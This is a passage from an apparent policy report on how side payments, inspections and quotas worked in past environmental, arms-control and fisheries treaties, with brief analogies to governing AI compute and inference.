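To get money, a country first submits a programme that describes its laws, monitoring and plan for ending the use of the chemicals. In its early years the fund approved individual projects. Later it made agreements for whole industries and released the money in stages. The *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026), by the protocol's technical panel (TEAP), notes that plans for phasing out HCFCs hold back 10 per cent of the funding for servicing refrigeration equipment until the final year. By the end of 2025 the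 fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, 87 per cent of which were complete.

### China and India after 1990

China had twelve factories making CFCs in 1989, and India had four. Both countries used few CFCs per person, but their demand was growing quickly. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had kept to the protocol's lenient terms for developing countries. Richer states therefore had a great deal to gain by paying them to do more than those terms required.

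The donors tied the size of the fund to who joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set the fund at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries became parties. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. When the parties adopted the deal, the Indian delegate said she would recommend that her government sign it, and the Chinese delegate said he would recommend ratification, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

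At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join the Montreal Protocol and member states raised the fund to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1991). According to Hansard, Britain understood that October that India would join once enough states had ratified the 1990 amendments to bring them into force, which would also make the promise of money binding. India joined in June 1992, and the fund's budget for its first three years reached $240 million.

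The evidence is better for China because it does not rest on timing alone. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, drew on interviews with officials from several ministries. The State Planning Commission had opposed joining the protocol because it feared slower growth. The chemical industry's ministry worried about depending on imported substitutes. The ministry in charge of refrigerators wanted to join because China could not otherwise export refrigerators containing CFCs to the protocol's parties. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical help.

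So the trade ban gave China a reason to join, and the fund met China's condition for joining. But the interviews took place in 1997, when China had been receiving money for years, and many were with officials at the environmental agency that managed the money. Those officials may have remembered the fund as more decisive than it was.

Indian officials were more reluctant than Chinese ones. About two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used these chemicals were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all. It also feared becoming dependent on foreign chemical companies. Pfluger argues that aid and the threat of sanctions together led to India's decision. But Pfluger also notes that the Indian users exported little, which suggests that the aid mattered more, although a ban could have cut India off from foreign supplies.

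The fund cannot be a general explanation for why developing countries joined. About twenty, including Mexico, Egypt and Kenya, were already parties when the London meeting opened. Some may have expected aid, but most used small amounts of CFCs and had little to lose.

Money also failed to persuade China to accept the next amendment, which restricted methyl bromide. Chinese farmers had no proven substitute for it, and the agriculture ministry and the tobacco monopoly opposed ratification. China could not get further money to test alternatives on its own farms without ratifying, yet it did not ratify until 2003, eleven years after the parties adopted the amendment.

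The fund probably improved compliance as well. China missed the reduction goals it had set itself for 1996, changed its methods and then met the protocol's 1999 freeze on CFCs. From 1998 the fund paid for China's halon phase-out each year only if China met that year's target. Zhao and Ortolano think the money was China's dominant incentive to comply.

Donors were less reliable. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands fell behind on their contributions for 1991 and 1992. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought donors had slowed down because developing countries had already ratified. Chinese officials pushed for an early phase-out partly because they feared the money would stop.

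Estimates differ on how much of the recipients' costs the fund covered. In *The Montreal Protocol*, the Indian organisation Development Alternatives put the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion, compared with $24 million approved over four years. But most of that cost had not yet fallen due, and a country negotiating for aid has an incentive to estimate high.

### The 2026 replenishment

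The parties renew the fund every three years. On 7 November 2026, in Kigali, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The table compares this with the two previous budgets, in millions of dollars.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, plus interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

To estimate need, the technical panel multiplies the reduction each country must still make in its use by a typical cost per kilogram for each industry. It then adds the cost of training and administration, and the money the fund has already promised. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the panel's latest estimate for 2027 to 2029 was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that.

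New contributions are 32 per cent lower than in the previous period, and lower than in any since 1994. The total is still the second largest ever because so much money is left over. The parties had asked the committee to commit the whole 2024–2026 budget by the end of 2026 if possible, but the carry-over equals about a third of that budget. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already criticised the fund for spending too little. Donors could reasonably ask why they should contribute more to a fund that was not spending what it had, so the smaller contributions may reflect slow spending as much as weaker support.

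The estimate of need is also somewhat flexible. The panel assumed that 19 eligible countries yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment in April 2026 would do so by 2029. Some payments could also wait until the next period. But even the lowest estimate exceeds the budget by more than $500 million, and delaying payments would make the next period more expensive. Most developing countries must cut HFC use by 10 per cent by 2029 and 30 per cent by 2035.

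The fund has so far put $295.6 million into reducing HFCs, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges*. Twenty-two of the protocol's parties, including Algeria, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment in November 2026, according to allAfrica. Aid has evidently not been enough to get them to ratify, although war or weak administration may explain some of the delays better than cost does.

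### Russia's bargain over Kyoto

When states negotiated Kyoto, Russia's emissions were already about a third below its target. Russia could sell the unused permits, which critics called "hot air". If a country has permits for 100 units, emits 65 and sells the other 35, the buyer can emit 35 more units without the seller cutting its emissions.

The surplus was in effect a side payment built into Russia's target. It lost much of its value in 2001, when the United States, the largest likely buyer, rejected the treaty. But the American decision gave Russia great bargaining power. Kyoto needed ratification by industrialised states that accounted for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. By early 2004, states accounting for about 44 per cent had ratified. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and Russia for 17, so Kyoto could not come into force unless one of them ratified.

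Russia had already used this position to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. The European Union, Kyoto's strongest supporter, was also negotiating the terms of Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The two sides reached agreement in May 2004, and President Putin said that the EU's willingness to compromise would speed up Russia's ratification of Kyoto. The Russian parliament approved the treaty that October.

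Putin's statement is strong evidence of a bargain, although neither side wrote one into the trade agreement. Ratification also cost Russia little, but some officials still objected, including Putin's economic adviser Andrei Illarionov, who argued that Kyoto would hold back growth.

The bargain led Russia to ratify but did not change its emissions. Russia sold few of its surplus permits and had nearly six billion tonnes' worth left at the end of 2012. It then refused a target for the second period. The bargain mainly affected other states, whose commitments became binding because Russia had joined.

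### Credits for making and destroying HFC-23

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let industrialised states meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it prevented, or the equivalent in another gas. Some of the largest projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

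Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, with 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the HFC-23 earns about 3.5 million credits. At €10 each, the credits are worth €35 million, while destroying the gas costs perhaps €0.7 million. If the factory improved its process and produced half as much HFC-23, it would lose half of its income from credits.

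The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits by 2012, for work that cost less than €100 million. A factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

The mechanism's board had foreseen part of the danger, so it restricted the credits to older factories and capped the amount of waste gas they could claim for. But factories still had reason to make as much of the gas as they could claim for. At two factories, the share of waste gas fell when the operators could not claim credits and rose again when they could. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a similar pattern in Russia, where factories under a related scheme increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels when they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

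Some of the credits represented real cuts, because the factories destroyed HFC-23 that many of them would otherwise have released. But the buyers paid about 50 times what it cost to destroy the gas. They could also use the credits to emit more at home, so total emissions rose wherever a factory had made extra gas to earn credits. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

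The Multilateral Fund now pays the eligible cost of reducing HFC-23 instead of the market value of the avoided warming. TEAP estimated in May 2026 that this work, together with preparing plans to reduce HFC production, would need about $12 million over the next three years. That estimate covers just a few countries, so it is not directly comparable with Wara's total. But there is little profit in making extra gas when a fund pays only the cost of destroying it. India went further in 2016 and ordered its producers to destroy HFC-23 at their own expense.

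### Climate finance under Paris

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, calculated that they missed the deadline and reached $116 billion in 2022. Some developing countries dispute that figure. A UNFCCC summary (2025) reports disagreement over whether the goal had been met even by 2022, and says the delay and the lack of an agreed way to count the money had damaged trust.

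Much of the dispute concerns loans. A country that borrows $100 million for ten years at 3 per cent when the market rate is 7 per cent saves $4 million a year in interest. Those savings are worth about $28 million in total today, but the donor may report the full $100 million as climate finance.

The current goal for climate finance is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, less than a quarter of the $1.3 trillion a year that states hope to raise from all sources. Unlike the ozone fund, which uses a scale to set each donor's share, the climate goal has no formula for dividing the $300 billion among donors. A government that gives too little can therefore deny that it has broken any promise of its own, which makes it easier for donors to free-ride.

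The record for 2025 and 2026 is mixed:

- Germany missed its own commitment of €6 billion for 2025, according to Eckstein (2026), in *Multilateral climate funds*.
- The United States withdrew support from the climate funds, including money it had already promised, as IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports.
- Pledges to the Global Environment Facility, which also pays for work on biodiversity and pollution, passed $4.5 billion in November 2026, by GEF figures. The previous round had raised about $5.3 billion.
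- The Green Climate Fund approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025 and another $1.33 billion at two board meetings in 2026, according to GCF.

States have agreed to triple the amount the United Nations climate funds pay out, from about $1.8 billion in 2022 to $5.5 billion in 2030. These figures are for money disbursed, not money approved for projects. Eckstein considers the increase achievable with existing resources, but the 2022 baseline was unusually low.

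Many developing countries also make part of their Paris targets conditional on aid. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to keep its emissions in 2030 about 32 per cent below its own forecast, or 43 per cent below with enough international support. Donors can see from the two targets what their money might buy, but Indonesia set both the forecast and the unconditional target. A government could set its unconditional target low to be paid for cuts it already planned.

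That same year a group of rich states and banks offered Indonesia $20 billion, mostly in loans, to move away from coal. The United States left the group in 2025. When a country's target is conditional on aid and the aid falls short, the country can miss the target without breaking its promise, and nobody can easily tell whether it would have met the target with more money.

It is also unclear how much finance affected membership of the Paris Agreement. The promise of money made it easier to reach a deal with developing countries, but joining and setting modest targets required little of them anyway. Iran, one of the few states outside the agreement, has linked joining to sanctions relief, which would be another kind of side payment.

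### Help with destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to pay for destroying its own weapons, but several received help. Russia had the largest declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes. The United States spent roughly $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye, in western Siberia, and Germany and other states helped with other sites. Russia still paid most of the cost.

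The US Congress held back construction money for the Shchuchye plant for two years and then set conditions, including a full account of Russia's arsenal. The conditions gave the United States some influence but also delayed the plant, which opened only in 2009. Russia missed the convention's deadlines and finished destroying its arsenal in 2017, though it would probably have taken longer without foreign help.

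Albania had been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention for years when officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard gas, in old bunkers. The United States paid for the destruction, and in 2007 Albania became the first state to eliminate its declared stockpile. The aid came too late to have caused Albania to join, but it made an expensive obligation manageable for a poor country.

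Destruction aid had little to do with why Libya and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Libya joined in 2004 because it wanted an end to sanctions and isolation. The United States, Germany and other states later helped it destroy its mustard gas, and in 2016 an international operation shipped its remaining chemicals to Germany. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. Foreign governments paid to remove and destroy about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, some of which were destroyed aboard an American ship. The aid made rapid destruction possible during a civil war, but it applied only to what Syria had declared. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined.

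### Seal skins and salmon

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Russia owned the most important islands, while Canadian and Japanese hunters shot seals in the open ocean. Hunting at sea was wasteful because many wounded animals sank, and it killed nursing mothers whose pups then starved. The herd on the American islands fell from perhaps two million to around 200,000.

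In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to ban the hunting of fur seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia would each give 15 per cent of the skins from their islands to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding island, would give 10 per cent of its skins to each of the other three.

The shares rewarded compliance almost automatically. If the American islands yielded 10,000 skins, Canada and Japan would each get 1,500, and if the herd recovered and the yield rose to 60,000, each would get 9,000. A country that returned to hunting at sea would reduce the herd that supplied its own payments. Sharing the benefits of AI in return for restraint would follow a similar principle.

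The herd needed time to recover, so the United States also paid Canada and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be repaid from later skins. If the United States stopped the hunt on land altogether, it owed each of them $10,000 a year.

The payment probably affected both whether states ratified the treaty and whether they complied with it. Earlier attempts to restrict hunting at sea had failed, partly because they did not bind Japan, and the herd grew to well over a million under the treaty. But the treaty also banned imports of skins taken at sea. The herd's earlier collapse had also made ocean hunting less profitable, so the payment only had to replace a shrinking income. The arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

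Pacific salmon created a similar conflict between Canada and the United States. Many Chinook salmon that hatch in American rivers swim north past Vancouver Island, where Canadian boats catch them. In 2008 Canada agreed to reduce its catch limit there by 30 per cent for ten years, and the United States agreed to pay it $30 million. Alaska accepted a 15 per cent cut. Canada used the money mainly to help fishermen leave the industry, including by buying back their licences.

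If the cut spared about 50,000 fish a year, the payment came to $60 a fish, roughly what a fisherman might have earned from selling one. The United States gained because more adult fish could return to its rivers, where several Chinook populations were at risk of extinction.

Both countries had belonged to the Pacific Salmon Treaty since 1985, so the payment deepened an existing treaty and did not affect ratification. It did not secure the salmon's recovery, because damaged rivers and poor conditions at sea also kept numbers low. In 2019 the two countries reduced their catch limits again.

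### How the payments compare

| Payment | Size compared with the recipient's cost | Effect on ratification | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Close to the agreed extra cost, though recipients often claimed more | Very likely decisive for China, and probably for India | Probably strong |
| Russia's surplus permits and trade deal | Far more, since meeting the target cost almost nothing | Probably decisive | None |
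| HFC-23 credits | About 50 times | None | Factories destroyed the gas, but some made more of it |
| Climate finance under Paris | Well below estimated needs | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Chemical weapons destruction | A minority in Russia, nearly all in Albania and Syria | Little or none | Faster destruction |
| Fur seal skins | Probably more than hunting at sea was earning | Probably decisive | Strong |
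| Salmon payment | Perhaps close to the value of the lost catch | None, as both were already parties | Lower catch limits |

Larger payments did not reliably bring better results. The HFC-23 credits were by far the most generous relative to cost and had some of the worst side effects. The fur seal and salmon payments were small sums between a few neighbours. The payers benefited directly, in seals or fish, and could see fairly quickly whether the other side had kept its promise.

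These examples probably make payments look more effective than they are, because failed offers rarely produce a treaty to study. They also don't show whether states would make similar bargains at a much larger scale. The Multilateral Fund has approved $4.38 billion in 35 years. The climate finance goal for 2035 is nearly 70 times that total every year, though it includes loans and private money.

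## What the Chemical Weapons Convention cost industry and governments

Chemical companies were not paid to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), told the US Congress that no government fund would cover the cost of hosting inspectors. The largest American producers supported the treaty anyway, partly because it let them keep making and selling nearly all their existing products. Governments with stockpiles to destroy faced much higher costs than the companies did.

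### How the rules reach a civilian factory

The convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. Enforcing the ban means inspecting civilian factories, because many weapon ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is one chemical step from mustard gas.

Besides the three schedules of listed chemicals, the rules cover a fourth class of plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Every year each government collects declarations from its firms and reports to the OPCW. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main rules:

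| Class | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Agreed for each plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

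Plants in the third and fourth classes face routine inspections only if they make more than 200 tonnes a year. In the fourth class, only producers have to file declarations, so a company that buys and uses acetone does not have to file one.

In a routine inspection, which implies no suspicion, inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-state executive council has 12 hours to block a frivolous request. If it does not, inspectors can arrive at the site about two days after the host government learns of the request, and they may stay for up to 84 hours.

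### One plant's declaration and inspection

Dixie Chemical was a fairly ordinary company among those affected by these rules. It employed about 200 people and made specialty organic chemicals in small batches at a plant in Pasadena, Texas. None of its products was on a schedule, but it expected to declare in the fourth class. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, described what declaring would involve.

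A plant like Dixie's fills in a three-page form each year with its name, location and a contact, and ticks a box for its production range. It does not have to name its chemicals or customers. The Commerce Department checks the form and passes the information to the office that deals with the OPCW. Johnson expected this to take some time but did not consider it unduly burdensome.

The OPCW chooses which plants in this class to inspect using software weighted to spread visits fairly among countries. If it chooses this plant, the staff have five days to work out which documents and equipment could reveal trade secrets. Johnson's main worry was that inspections would expose these secrets. An inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, ingredients and catalyst. Makers of bulk chemicals can often buy such knowledge from each other, but a specialty firm develops its own and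 depends on keeping it secret.

When the inspectors arrive, they agree on a plan with the plant's managers. They then tour the site, examine records and may ask workers to take samples. They see the production area under managed access, which means the hosts can negotiate over what to show, as long as they find another way to answer reasonable questions. A firm with a secret catalyst, for example, could offer samples of its raw materials and finished product but withhold the mixture in between. Government officials escort the inspectors throughout, and an FBI agent is on site to watch for spying. Afterwards the company has 90 days to tell the government what the visit cost.

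### The burden in hours and dollars

The Commerce Department told the Senate in 1997 that it expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations, over 90 per cent of them in the fourth class. It also expected about 40 inspections a year. Its Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) later tested the forms on nine companies and published detailed estimates in *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999).

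| Class | Companies expected to declare | Hours per declaration | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 36 | 10.6 | 382 |
| Schedule 2 | 62 | 11.9 | 738 |
| Schedule 3 | 156 | 2.5 | 390 |
| Other organic chemicals | 1,911 | 5.3 | 10,128 |

Short notifications about Schedule 1 chemicals add 18 hours, bringing the total to 11,656 hours. At $27 an hour plus 20 per cent for overheads, the declarations would cost industry about $378,000 a year, or $172 for each plant in the fourth class.

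Inspections would cost companies more than declarations. The bureau expected a company to spend $54,172 on each inspection, or $2.2 million a year for 40 inspections. Declarations and inspections together would cost about $2.5 million a year, in an industry with annual sales of over $365 billion. The government expected to spend $1.1 million a year on processing declarations and $4.4 million on hosting inspectors, more than the companies would spend.

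If the OPCW chose sites at random, 40 inspections a year among 2,000 sites would mean about one visit to each site every 50 years. Spread over that time, the cost of a visit comes to about $1,100 a year. The OPCW would probably inspect a plant like Dixie's even less often, because it gives priority to plants that handle more dangerous chemicals.

These estimates rest on very little data. The bureau based the cost of an inspection on two rehearsals, one at a Schedule 1 plant and one at a Schedule 2 plant. Its figure for Schedule 3 declarations came from two companies, which may be why these declarations appear to take less time than the simpler ones for the fourth class.

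Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year worldwide. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The Office of Technology Assessment had thought inspectors might make a few thousand visits a year to military and industrial sites combined.

The OPCW's entire budget is €83 million a year. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of that, largely because the United States had not paid its share, as Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The OPCW's new head warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Even cheap industry inspections can depend on a few large contributors paying on time.

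### The Senate fight of 1997

Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War, and the industry later lobbied successfully to stop the Senate from approving the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The companies came to favour a ban because of the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work could ruin their reputation. By the late 1970s they no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no weapons sales to lose.

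The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978 and helped design the inspections. In 1991 it joined foreign trade associations in asking negotiators to open many more plants to inspection. This would spread the burden more evenly and make it harder for governments to hide weapons production in ordinary factories. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried that it would bring inspectors into sensitive military sites. The final treaty adopted only part of the proposal.

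The Senate had planned to vote on the convention in September 1996 but did not, because the treaty's supporters were short of votes. The convention would come into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate had not approved it by then, American companies would face its restrictions on trade in scheduled chemicals between members and non-members. Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that the United States had itself insisted on these restrictions.

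The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that the restrictions would put $600 million a year of American sales at risk, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was only 1 per cent of the industry's exports, but it was 240 times the estimated yearly cost of complying. Even if companies kept only 10 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, they would lose 24 times as much by staying out as by joining. Barrett's model requires this kind of penalty on outsiders, and for the chemical industry it was easily large enough.

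Trade associations for smaller chemical makers, drug companies and biotechnology firms also supported ratification. Opponents replied that most of the businesses affected had never heard of the treaty. The publisher Steve Forbes told the Senate that it would burden up to 8,000 companies. Spring (1996) estimated in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty would directly cost businesses up to $200 million a year, 80 times the later official estimate.

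The opponents had better arguments about trade secrets. Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described tests in which scientists analysed samples from two industrial plants. At one, they could tell that the plant had been making a chemical, even though production had stopped at least three weeks earlier. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it. Bailey argued that a spy posing as an inspector could collect such samples with a handkerchief.

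Opponents also objected to searches without warrants. The US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, and courts normally issue criminal search warrants only when there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A foreign government might request a challenge inspection without showing probable cause. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, also argued that big companies could handle the paperwork far better than small ones, so the treaty might even protect big companies from competition.

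The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force, and attached 28 conditions. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, announced his support only on the day of the vote, after President Clinton wrote that the United States would be prepared to withdraw if other members misused the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. So the cost to industry was probably not the main worry of the last undecided senators.

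### Which side was right about the burden?

Some of the worst forecasts came from companies that the rules barely affected. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reporting at its three refineries, but the American rules exempt the products of oil refining. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings, was holding back an expansion that would have employed 200 to 300 people. The rules exempt plastics too, and a firm that only uses acetone has nothing to declare. One Sterling Chemicals executive signed the Chemical Manufacturers Association's letter of support, while another wrote on the same day that preparing for and hosting an inspection would cost at least $200,000.

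The first inspections of American companies took place in 2000. The first seven companies inspected told Congress's auditors that the inspections had cost them $6,000 to $107,000 (Brock 2000, *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*). The official estimate of $54,172 is near the middle of that range. Kevin Kearns, who represented medium-sized manufacturers at the 1997 hearing, had warned that costs could reach $500,000.

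The auditors could not check the companies' figures, and the companies counted different things. One company stopped production during the visit for safety reasons and included the lost business in its figure, and two hired outside lawyers. All seven handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, so a visit to a plant like Dixie's should cost less.

The seven companies also believed they had protected their trade secrets. One had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom, and others had covered pipe labels or kept sensitive information off the control-room screens. None reported bad publicity. This is encouraging, but seven companies over a few months are a small sample, and a company might never find out that a careful spy had succeeded.

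Supporters made mistakes as well. The White House group said that small firms were unlikely to face inspection. But plants in the fourth class became open to inspection in 2000, and in 2024 and 2025 the OPCW planned to carry out most of its industry inspections at these plants, 130 out of 200 a year. Any one small plant still has little chance of a visit.

Both sides also spent a great deal of effort on challenge inspections, the surprise searches that businesses feared and that were supposed to catch weapons production at undeclared sites. No state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century.

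Overall, the supporters' estimates were much closer to what happened, partly because the opponents' objections led to protections that kept the burden down.

### The safeguards and what Congress added

The convention limits what inspectors can learn and repeat. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and its inspectors sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. If an inspector seriously breaches confidentiality, the organisation can lift the inspector's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case. Governments can also refuse particular inspectors, and the United States has used this right to keep out Cubans and Iranians.

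Under the Senate's conditions, the government needs a warrant to inspect a company without its consent. An administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime, is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

Congress went further in the 1998 law that put the convention into effect:

- The president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
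- Inspectors cannot send samples abroad for analysis.
- Companies do not have to report mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The Bureau of Export Administration later raised the Schedule 2 figure to 30 per cent, to match the rules of America's main trading partners.
- By-products that go straight into a plant's waste do not count towards its production.
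- Officials who deliberately leak a company's secrets can go to prison.

The exemptions for mixtures and waste save paperwork at little risk, since extracting useful amounts of a weapon ingredient from a weak mixture is rarely practical. The first two exemptions are more damaging. If other members claimed the same rights, a government hiding a weapons programme could refuse an inspection on national security grounds, or insist that suspicious samples be tested only on its own territory.

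### The much larger bill for destroying stockpiles

The United States had about 28,000 tonnes of chemical agent to destroy. When Congress ordered the destruction of most of it in 1985, officials expected to finish by 1994 for less than $2 billion. By 2002 the estimate had risen to $23.7 billion, and the final cost was about $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million a tonne. By the bureau's 1999 estimates, declarations and inspections cost American companies and the government a combined $8 million or so a year, about one five-thousandth of the final cost of destruction.

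Destroying the weapons was difficult and dangerous. Some of the old rockets contained nerve agent, explosives and fuel, and some had started to leak. The Army thought carrying the weapons across the country to one plant was too risky, and Congress later forbade it, so the Army had to destroy them at nine sites. People living nearby feared the smoke from incinerators. In Kentucky and Colorado, their opposition led the government to develop other methods, which took many more years.

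The convention gave its members ten years to destroy their weapons and allowed an extension of up to five, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explained before the Senate voted. The United States could not meet the April 2007 deadline and obtained the full extension. When the extension ran out in April 2012, the United States still had about a tenth of its stockpile. It destroyed the last weapons in July 2023, more than 16 years after the original deadline.

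The $40 billion is poor evidence of what states will pay because of a treaty. Congress had ordered the destruction 12 years before the United States joined the convention, so most of the spending would probably have happened anyway. The convention added deadlines and inspectors, and made it harder to change plans as costs rose. Taxpayers in general also covered the cost, which was politically easier than concentrating it on a few companies. No company lost a product, and the destruction plants brought jobs to the places where they were built.

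Chemical companies gave up some staff time and privacy but could keep expanding. A factory that doubles its output of phosgene for plastics has to declare the larger amount, but nobody can use the convention to make it produce less. The main exception is the one-tonne national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals. Even there, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) concluded that American law gave officials no power to make a plant stop or limit production. Governments could inspect AI data centres in much the same way, but a binding limit on inference would also require the owners to sell less than their customers wanted to buy, which the chemical industry never had to agree to.

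## Fishing quotas: dividing a fixed total among states

Fishing fleets have to accept limits on how much they sell. Fishing is the only one of the four cases in which states must divide a continuing, profitable activity under a fixed total, as they would under a world cap on inference.

### From scientific advice to national quotas

A quota starts with an estimate of how many fish are in the sea. In the northeast Atlantic, governments rely on the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that estimates stocks from reported catches, surveys, egg counts and tagged fish. ICES then advises on the largest catch that should keep the stock productive.

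ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows how such advice works. When mackerel are plentiful, fleets can take roughly one adult fish in six each year. If the spawning stock falls below 4.12 million tonnes, the normal rule reduces fishing pressure in proportion. In 2025 the stock was 2.74 million tonnes, two-thirds of that, so the rule would have cut fishing pressure by a third. But the stock was also below 3.07 million tonnes, the limit under which it may produce too few young, so ICES advised a deeper cut.

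The advice is not binding, and the total allowable catch that ministers agree on is often higher because they also care about jobs. They divide the total among states by percentage, and each government shares its quota among its own boats. Skippers record their catches, satellites track the vessels, and inspectors check landings. Some regional bodies deduct any excess catch from the offender's next quota.

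Quotas do little to limit catches without such checks. Scottish courts fined skippers and fish processors for landing about £63 million of undeclared mackerel and herring between 2002 and 2005.

Most regional bodies also let a member opt out of a decision by objecting within a set period. In 1995 the commission for the northwest Atlantic gave the European Union 3,400 tonnes of a 27,000-tonne total for Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada, whose share was 16,300 tonnes, seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. The settlement gave the EU a larger share and put an observer on every vessel.

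The right to object makes states more willing to join, but it lets them ignore the decisions that burden them most. A newer commission for the South Pacific lets a member object only if a decision discriminates against it or breaks international law. A member that objects must adopt an equivalent measure of its own, which a panel reviews.

### Reasonable claims that add up to too much

Suppose three states share a stock that can support a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year. They could divide it in several ways, shown here in thousands of tonnes:

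| Basis for the shares | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past catches | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Where the fish live now | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Dependence on fishing for jobs | 20 | 45 | 35 | 100 |
| What each state claims | 60 | 45 | 40 | 145 |

Each of the three states has a reasonable argument for dividing the total on the basis that gives it the largest share. If all three catch what they claim, they will together exceed the limit by 45 per cent.

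Scaling every claim down in proportion would bring the total back to 100 and give B 31. But B could raise its claim to 65 and get 39. Basing shares on past catches creates a similar problem, because a state that fishes heavily during the talks improves its record. With inference, the United States might argue for shares based on current use, and India for shares based on population.

The facts can be uncertain too. For mackerel, the Coastal States Working Group tried to work out how much of the catch came from each country's waters. The data did not include this, so the group estimated it from how much of each square of sea belonged to each country.

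### Atlantic bluefin tuna

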